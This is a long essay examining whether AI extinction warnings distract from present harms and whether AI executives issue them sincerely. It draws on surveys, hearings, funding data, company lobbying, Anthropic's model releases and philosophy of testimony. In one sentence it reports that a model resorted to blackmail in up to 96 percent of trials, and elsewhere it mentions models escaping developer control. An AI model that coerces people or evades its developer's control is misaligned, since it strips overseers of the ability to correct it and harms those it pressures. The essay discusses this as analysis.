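Extinction warnings are unlikely to distract people from present harms if few people pay attention to them. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average,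 followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, so they don't show that warnings about extinction move nobody. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. But Google search data supports the result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

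Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They hope that public anger about these issues will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of extinction. If campaigners follow this advice, people who fear extinction will be paying for publicity about present harms.

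Grunewald's data on searches and followers cover the months around the 2023 statement. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose, searches for copyright fell somewhat, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same amount. He admits that the model probably omits other causes. Several prominent critics of the warnings, including Emily Bender, gained followers faster during and after the wave of publicity, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to respond to the warnings.

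The evidence on public concern is fairly good and counts against the charge of distraction. Reading a few warnings does not make people care less about present harms and may make them care slightly more. Years of news coverage could have a different effect, but so far the public has shown little sign of being preoccupied with extinction.

### Policy attention

Displacement is more plausible here because legislators don't have time for everything the public worries about. Grunewald found only one attempt to explain how it would work, in the Noema essay on the "illusion" of existential risk. According to the essay, people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Grunewald replies that a new concern about AI could take time from subjects unrelated to AI, or could bring other AI problems onto the agenda with it.

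President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first large test. It came five months after the extinction statement and still covered many present harms. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention", yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and electoral interference.

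The British AI safety summit in November 2023 is some evidence that extinction warnings do distract from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Even if the organisers were right to say that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, the guests spent most of those sessions on other subjects.

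Newer evidence comes from US states, which have passed far more AI laws than Congress. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with research papers on the risks of AI.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
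| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The last row of the table shows that many state officials studied AI without being distracted by extinction warnings. They may have left such dangers to Washington, so the table does not show what happens where the warnings are taken seriously. The committees' reports were enthusiastic about AI, discussing benefits in more depth than risks in every sector and mentioning no risks at all in farming. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups.

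In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. She found that three ideas drew attention away from present harms: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead of China. The same ideas also worked against people worried about catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified, had signed the letter asking for a pause, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Other hearings in the series dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

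Leach's study gives some indirect support to the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Russell told the senators that AI able to match people in every area could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. A scientist who warns about AI can therefore strengthen the promise of benefits that, in Leach's account, makes legislators overlook present harms. But the distraction comes from the promise, which executives who never mention extinction also make.

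The main setbacks for rules on present harms came from people who wanted less regulation of any kind. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed its provisions on discrimination as well as those on powerful models. His administration also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected.

None of this settles how officials set their agendas in private. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), calls the question contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, and it notes that the Hoes and Gilardi experiments do not settle questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulation. Minutes or drafts showing that an official dropped a rule on bias to make room for one on extinction would be much better evidence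 than topic counts. On present evidence, warnings displaced other subjects at particular events such as the British summit, but not in American legislation as a whole.

### Money and research effort

Grunewald found no sign in 2023 that organisations working on present harms were losing their funders. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable.

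These figures cover only a few months after the extinction statement, and foundations often take that long to approve a grant. Grunewald thought they ruled out a sudden collapse but not a slow decline. They also don't show whether grants would have been larger without the warnings.

Much more money has since gone to AI safety, from Coefficient Giving among others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute. Large totals alone are not evidence that safety has displaced work on present harms. A donor who made a fortune in cryptocurrency and fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI, in which case researchers on bias have lost no funding. Evidence of displacement would be foundations that moved money from work on discrimination to work on extinction, or applicants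 who were turned down because of such a move.

Researchers' time is harder to expand than donors' budgets. Someone who spends three years studying whether models hide their goals can't spend those years studying hiring software. Some of the many new applicants to MATS, the safety training programme, probably gave up other work on the effects of AI, while others would have worked on advertising at technology companies. AI companies' preference for alignment over research on bias has a commercial explanation, and calling it decoy research would require evidence that the companies planned it as a distraction.

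Extinction warnings are most likely to displace work on present harms when they compete for researchers' time, because researchers can't spend the same hours on both. The evidence for displacement is also weakest here. Nobody has published a record of grants and careers that would show whether any work on present harms has been lost, or how much.

### True warnings can distract too

Even if all three kinds of displacement were large, the extinction argument would be no weaker. Grunewald makes a comparison with environmentalism. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, and campaigns about climate change may have drawn attention away from it. Grunewald is not sure whether they did. Deaths from air pollution have fallen as a share of the total in richer countries, but they might have fallen faster. Even if the campaigns did distract from air pollution, that would not be evidence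 that the climate isn't warming. Likewise, a false warning could do some good, for instance by leading to safety tests that also uncover discrimination.

Some critics frame the charge of distraction as a dispute about priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by the AI education group fast.ai the day after the extinction statement, accepted that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely. It argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, because people could do great damage with AI well before any system could do so on its own. This directly answers the statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction a "global priority".

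Ranking extinction against present harms requires an estimate of how likely extinction is. If the chance is negligible, time spent on it is wasted, even if that time would not have gone to present harms. If the chance is one in twenty, moving some money and attention from other problems may be justified, and should not be called a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* adds that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Thorstad thinks that interest and money should match the strength of the argument for extinction risk, and he tries to show that a central part of that argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, has not been established in the form the argument needs. Grunewald came to think that the debate about distraction mattered less than he had supposed, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue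 about.

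## Testing claims about interests against what companies do

The claim that AI executives warn of extinction because it benefits them is a causal claim, and researchers can test it much as they tested the distraction charge. Steve Woolgar criticised sociologists for choosing an interest after seeing what someone did, because an analyst can then always find one that fits. To test the claim fairly, researchers would name the interest first, work out what it would lead a company to do, and check whether other explanations predict the same thing.

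### Three hypotheses

There are at least three explanations of an executive's warning:

- Profit: the executive warns for gain, and would stop if warning stopped paying.
- Belief: the executive thinks the danger is real, and would warn even at a loss.
- Belief that pays: the executive thinks the danger is real, and the warning also brings in money or influence. The gain may affect which remedies the executive prefers.

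A company could gain from an extinction warning in several ways. Investors may pay more for a technology that sounds all-powerful, which is the effect behind Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype. The warning may also bring prestige that attracts recruits and customers. Frightened legislators may pass rules that a large company can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. Critics call it regulatory capture when a company bends regulation to its own advantage in this way.

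Each way a company might benefit from extinction warnings predicts different behaviour. A company that wants investment should sound most alarmed when it addresses investors. If it wants prestige, it should time its warnings to product launches and exaggerate what its products can do. If it wants to burden small rivals, it should support expensive rules that don't exempt them.

| | Profit | Belief | Belief that pays |
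|---|---|---|---|
| Before having a stake | Silence | Warnings | Warnings |
| In private | Little concern | Concern | Concern |
| When warning would lose money | Silence | Warnings | Fewer or milder warnings |
| Laws | Rules that burden rivals | Rules that bind the company too | Binding rules, until they cost too much |
| Sacrifices | None | Large | Small, or partly repaid |

When a warning is good for business, an analyst cannot tell from the warning alone whether the people giving it believe it or are seeking profit. The analyst also needs to know what they said before they had anything to sell, and what they did when a warning began to hurt their business.

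### Who warned, and who played the danger down

Sam Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, months before OpenAI launched. That June, while he was helping to set up the company, he mentioned the danger and the business together, saying that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Elon Musk had been warning since 2014, but his record is more suspicious because he signed the pause letter of March 2023 in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI, and a pause would have helped a latecomer catch up.

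Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, which counts against the claim that extinction warnings are good for business in general. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia told the New Yorker that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so a company could evidently profit from AI without warning about it.

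Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

A defender of the profit hypothesis could answer that only start-ups need attention, so founders should stop issuing warnings as their companies grow. Altman fits this prediction. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and the only drawback he specified in a 2024 essay on the coming age of AI was change in the labour market. He may, however, have changed his mind or come under pressure from investors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved the other way. He wrote at length about the benefits of AI in 2024, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published two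 months before his company's shares went on sale, called on the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic's share listing offers a direct test of the investment route. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section on risks at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The law requires companies to disclose risks, so the warning's inclusion reveals little about motives, and its prominence is better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who fears extinction himself, read the whole prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company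 as possible. Anthropic was therefore quieter about the danger when addressing investors than Amodei had been in his essay the month before. The investment route would lead us to expect the opposite, although investors could also have read the essay.

Former employees are useful witnesses to what people say in private. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that the fears of people building AI were sincere. Gold (2026) credits this remark with alarming some members of Congress in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. But Coxon was describing colleagues, and he could not know what every chief executive believed.

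### What companies asked legislators for

SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, gave companies a chance to support binding rules. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups were exempt. Opponents argued that it would still hurt start-ups that build on free models from larger companies, because those companies might stop releasing them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

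OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that Altman signed the extinction statement to bring about regulation. It also fits poorly with the belief hypothesis, because a company whose head feared extinction might have been expected to accept safety tests. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. In 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would write several state laws into national law and then prevent states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that most of the commentary focused on why OpenAI had written the proposal. A better test of its motives would be to compare what the proposal would require of OpenAI with what the state laws already required.

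Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian bill, in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Five weeks later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media.

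Sacks was right that Anthropic had supported state regulation, but his claim about start-ups does not fit SB 53 well, because the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The company also gained little favour with the federal government. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and stressed how much Anthropic agreed with the administration, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reports that Amodei rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President Vance's views. Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, had been an early backer of its rival OpenAI. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after he had left office, according to Fortune (2026).

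In June 2026 Anthropic was still calling for "more serious and binding regulation", and it said that state laws should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals (Quartz, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. These companies took different positions even though they were in the same market and had much the same commercial interests.

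The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026 looks worse for the company. Anthropic had been circulating it privately in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
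- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Outside evaluators would register with the department, but the companies they inspected could pay them.
- The law would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the draft let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the least bothersome inspection at the lowest price. The draft would require judges to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but not the harm of leaving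 the model in use. Hashim conceded that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a statement. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, and Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) answers him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He replied that nobody can weigh harms and benefits at leisure when a mistake might be permanent, and he thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

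This accusation differs from Sacks's. He said that the company used fear to obtain heavy rules, while the safety advocates said that it feared the danger and still proposed light ones. The draft gives little support to the idea of a plot against start-ups, since weak inspections and a high bar for blocking models would also help small developers. It fits fairly well with the view that Anthropic believes its warnings and also benefits from them, because the company asked for regulation but sought to limit tightly the government's strongest power over its own products. Anthropic had quarrelled with the White House, so it might also have had honest reasons for wanting a judge involved.

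### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences first. The danger was cyberattack, not extinction, so the case can test only whether Anthropic means what it says about dangerous products. But the company made a definite decision, and the results appeared within months.

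Critics read the announcement as marketing. In *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (2026), Ismael Kherroubi Garcia compares it with a sales tactic that the engineer Gene Amdahl attributed to IBM in the 1970s. Amdahl said IBM's salespeople spread fear, uncertainty and doubt about his rival products. Kherroubi Garcia thinks AI companies now spread fear about their own products to look like the only people who can be trusted to control them. He cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because of possible misuse. OpenAI released it in full that November and no wave of abuse followed, so the precedent favours his suspicion.

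| | Marketing by fear | Belief | Belief that pays | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Exaggerated | Real | Real | Hostile officials took them seriously |
| Length of the restriction | Until publicity peaks | Until the model is safe, however long that takes | Until it is safe enough to sell | Nine weeks |
| Safeguards at release | Mostly for show | Strong | Strong enough to defend in public | Blocks on risky biology and hacking requests |
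| Price | High | No prediction | High | Twice that of the previous best model |

The most useful evidence about the model's abilities comes from people who had no wish to flatter Anthropic. Officials in the Trump administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in their statements and actions after the announcement. These officials could have been fooled, but they had access to government experts and a political reason to call the warning a stunt.

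On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Less than three months earlier, the company had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new safeguards block dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity and usually pass them to a weaker model. At least 95 percent of sessions ran on Fable 5 alone. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release.

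The price and the timing fit both marketing and profitable belief, though they fit the belief hypothesis only if the safeguards had become good enough in nine weeks. A product manager at Anthropic told Nolan that growing confidence in the safeguards was the reason for the release, and the company said that it had tested them extensively. Tests by outsiders trying to get past the safeguards could have supplied better evidence. The marketing hypothesis does not easily explain the model's real abilities or the nine weeks in which Anthropic turned away paying customers. Anthropic may have given up less revenue than it seems, because a company without enough chips to serve everyone would have had to restrict a large new model anyway.

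In a smaller episode, Goldman (2026) reported the day after the release that Anthropic had dropped a policy of covertly limiting Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. Publicity is an unlikely motive for a restriction that was meant to be secret. Anthropic may have feared that the model would speed up the development of more dangerous ones, or it may have wanted to hold back rival laboratories that used it, and the restriction would have served either purpose.

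Of the three explanations, the case best supports the one in which the company believes its warnings and also profits from them. The danger was probably real and the company did restrict the model, but it also sold a version of it at a high price shortly before offering its shares to the public.

### The six-week delay

A sacrifice is evidence of belief to the extent that a believer would be more likely to make it than a cynic. Consider an observer who thinks an executive is equally likely to be a believer or a cynic. If 60 percent of believers and 40 percent of cynics would make a certain sacrifice, seeing the executive make it should raise the observer's confidence that he is a believer from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If 60 percent of believers and 5 percent of cynics would make it, the observer's confidence should rise to about 92 percent. Gestures that please the public and require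 little sacrifice are closer to the first case.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, which by itself required no sacrifice. METR, a non-profit evaluator that was examining Anthropic's internal data at the time, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

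On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

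Anthropic's shares closed 15.86 percent higher that day, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The delay does not account for all of the rise. The shares had been below their offer price the week before and attracted bargain hunters, Alphabet's shares rose 7.4 percent on the same day, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in an important kind of encryption. The rise also doesn't show what Amodei expected when he made the decision, but it makes the delay hard to describe as a heavy financial sacrifice.

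The delay may make little difference to the danger either. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the estimate thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep working while the large training run waits. The 14-day rule would do more if the company kept to it throughout, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks on the same team's estimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these forecasters want stronger measures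 than Amodei does, and their figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the pledge to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Anthropic's transfer of staff may be a better sign that it believes its warnings, because skilled researchers are scarce and outside evaluators working inside the company could check whether they had really changed jobs. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. But Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by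 the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters.

Some critics think AI companies can prove their warnings are sincere only by stopping work on the technology. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that executives who believed their products might destroy humanity would stop building them and try to stop everyone else, and that executives who don't believe it are frightening millions of people for money. He leaves out people who think a rival will build the technology if they don't. Their reasoning may be wrong, and even disastrous, but it is not insincere. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.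 They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down.

That reply can make a company's sincerity impossible to test, if both speeding up and slowing down are treated as consistent with it. A better test is what the company does when it could bind its rivals as well. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that its business plan depends on AI helping to build better AI. If Congress considered limiting this for every company and Anthropic lobbied against the limit, the excuse of competition would fail. The October draft contained no such limit, partly, according to Cimino, because the ideas were too new to turn into law.

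### The stakes of critics and accelerationists

People who reject extinction warnings have interests too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which published Kherroubi Garcia's article, lists its partners at the foot of the page. They include the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM founded, and the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI models. Strict safety rules could restrict such models. Kherroubi Garcia also runs a company, Kairoi. He asks readers to see technology companies' public announcements as attempts to accumulate wealth, but it would be a mistake to dismiss his article by applying the same reasoning to these ties. A list of partners doesn't show that anyone paid for an opinion, and his criticism of "Big Tech" covers several of the partners' founders.

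For AI ethics researchers, as for executives, the best evidence of belief is what they said before it brought them money and what they lost by saying it. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the Ford Foundation and others support. Her criticism predates those grants, as Altman's fears predate his company. Bender and Hanna now have a book to sell, but Bender was making similar arguments long before it appeared.

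Much less money is at stake for these researchers than for AI companies. Ford's grants to the institute are about a million dollars each, while Anthropic's value rose by $190 billion in a day. But a small grant can matter a great deal to an organisation that depends on it. Reputation may matter more than money for both camps. A critic who has said for years that language models can't reason risks their reputation by admitting that the models have become very good at mathematics, as does a safety researcher who reports that a frightening tendency was easy to remove. An analyst looking for sacrifices could count admissions like these in both camps.

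Claims about accelerationists' interests are harder to test. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI and has helped to fund the political group Leading the Future, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. An investor who thinks AI is safe and one who doesn't care whether it is would both buy shares in AI companies and oppose restrictions on them, so lobbying against restrictions doesn't show whether an accelerationist is motivated by profit or belief. Better evidence would be if one of them backed a rule that reduced the value of his own investments, or kept opposing government interference when the government offered his companies a subsidy.

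## What evidence about motives does to an argument

Suppose the evidence about AI companies' motives were less mixed, and a leaked memo proved that an executive had signed the 2023 extinction statement purely to attract investors. A reader who learned this should trust him less. She should also think extinction less likely if she had believed in the danger because he said so, but not if she had worked through the extinction argument herself, because the memo contains no new evidence about how machines would behave.

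### Judging a belief by its origin

Adolf Hitler disliked smoking and gave his own money to a German institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, tobacco companies were quick to bring up this history. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2021) gives this as an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief or practice merely by its origin. German researchers of the time had discovered that smoke harms bystanders, which is true whatever government they worked under.

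The circumstantial ad hominem is a similar mistake. It means rejecting what people say because of their circumstances, such as their job or shareholdings. "Altman runs an AI company, so AI can't be dangerous" is an example. Few critics write anything so crude, but readers may draw the same conclusion from an article that describes executives' wealth at length but barely covers the extinction argument.

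Reasoning from origins can also be sound. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) gives the example of believing that the cat is on the mat after seeing it there from a few feet away in daylight. Good eyesight in good light is reliable, so the belief is almost certainly true. But an unreliable source doesn't show that a belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so a belief that came from one may well be true.

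Klement thinks a bad origin counts against the truth of a belief only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything her parents believe. A critic who infers from executives' motives that AI is safe would therefore have to show that such executives' warnings are usually wrong, not just that the executives would issue them whether or not AI was dangerous.

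Klement describes another case that fits the 2023 statement closely. People sometimes infer that a belief is true because its truth best explains why so many others hold it. He calls this a self-referential abductive argument. Someone reasons this way if she thinks that so many eminent scientists would not have signed the statement unless the danger were real. A critic can fairly reply that grants, company shares or the example of colleagues explain the signatures better. If the critic is right, this argument fails, though the danger may still be real.

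Some people on the safety side also accept that the origins of a belief matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what could determine whether a belief is reliable if its causes don't. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can work through all the positions it considers, but people trust its moves because they understand how it searches.

### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

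In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. Suppose a woman has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. His testimony is rebutting evidence because it is a reason to think her conclusion is false. Seeing a black swan would be stronger rebutting evidence.

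Next, Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This is undercutting evidence because it removes her reason for relying on Herbert. It isn't evidence about the colour of swans, and Herbert may have been right by accident. She can now go back to thinking that all swans are white, though Simon hasn't supported that conclusion, because the swans she has seen are the only evidence she has left.

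A person who has always assumed that humanity will survive the century might start to doubt it after reading the extinction statement. If she then learns that some signatories had money at stake, her assumption regains whatever support it had before. That may not have been much, since many people have never asked why they expect humanity to survive.

*Pollock’s Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) objects that the two categories leave out some important ways of attacking an argument. For extinction warnings, it helps to separate an attack on a premise from an attack on the speaker.

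| What the critic attacks | Example | What the reader loses if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | A signatory owns shares in an AI company | A reason to take his word |
| A premise | Most goals give a machine no reason to seize power | Any argument that needs the premise |
| The conclusion | People could always switch off a dangerous system | The belief that AI could cause extinction |

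Refuting a premise doesn't prove that AI is safe either, since AI might endanger humanity for some other reason. But it defeats the argument for everyone who relied on that premise, including people who had never heard of the signatories.

### Testimony and argument

In a trial, a witness says she saw the defendant at the scene. The jurors have only her word for it, so they need to know whether someone bribed her. The defence lawyer then argues that the defendant was twenty miles away ten minutes earlier and had no car. The lawyer earns a fee for saying this, but the jurors can check the distance on a map. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* likewise says that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but that whether a person lies has no bearing on whether their argument is sound.

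The 2023 statement is testimony because it gives no reasons. Häggström's three premises are an argument, and a reader can examine them without knowing who wrote them. Many texts mix testimony and argument. When Anthropic reports that a model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials, a reader who can't run the tests has to take the company's word for the figure, but she can judge for herself what it implies about more capable systems.

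An experiment suggests how strongly people react to a conflict of interest. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave participants scientific claims about invented or unfamiliar subjects, each from a named scientist. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Participants read some claims alone and others with a criticism attached, then rated their attitude to each on a six-point scale. The figures are the average changes each criticism produced.

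| Criticism | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist made up data for this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist made up data for an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a poor university | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

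The differences among the first four rows were too small to be statistically reliable, so a financial interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the research. A critic can evidently do this much damage to a claim without showing that it is wrong. The participants weren't necessarily being unreasonable, because they knew only what the scientist told them about the subject, and his interest was a good reason to rely on him less. The experiment compared the criticised claims with the same claims backed by the scientist's word, so it can't show whether participants overreacted by becoming more sceptical than if they had never heard from him.

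The last two rows look less reasonable. A sloppy scientist's word is also poor evidence, yet participants hardly marked him down for sloppiness. If readers treat AI experts the same way, they will give too much weight to who owns shares and too little to who has been good at predicting what AI can do.

### How far a warning should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *p* be the probability that a reader gives a claim before she hears a warning about it, which statisticians call her prior. Let *a* be the chance that the speaker would issue the warning if the claim were true, and *b* the chance that he would issue it if the claim were false. After hearing him, she should give the claim a probability of

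*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Here are four speakers, with invented figures, for a reader whose prior is 10 percent.

| Speaker | Would warn if the claim were true | Would warn if it were false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns whatever the facts are | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Gains by warning but takes some notice of the facts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Has little at stake | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
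| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |

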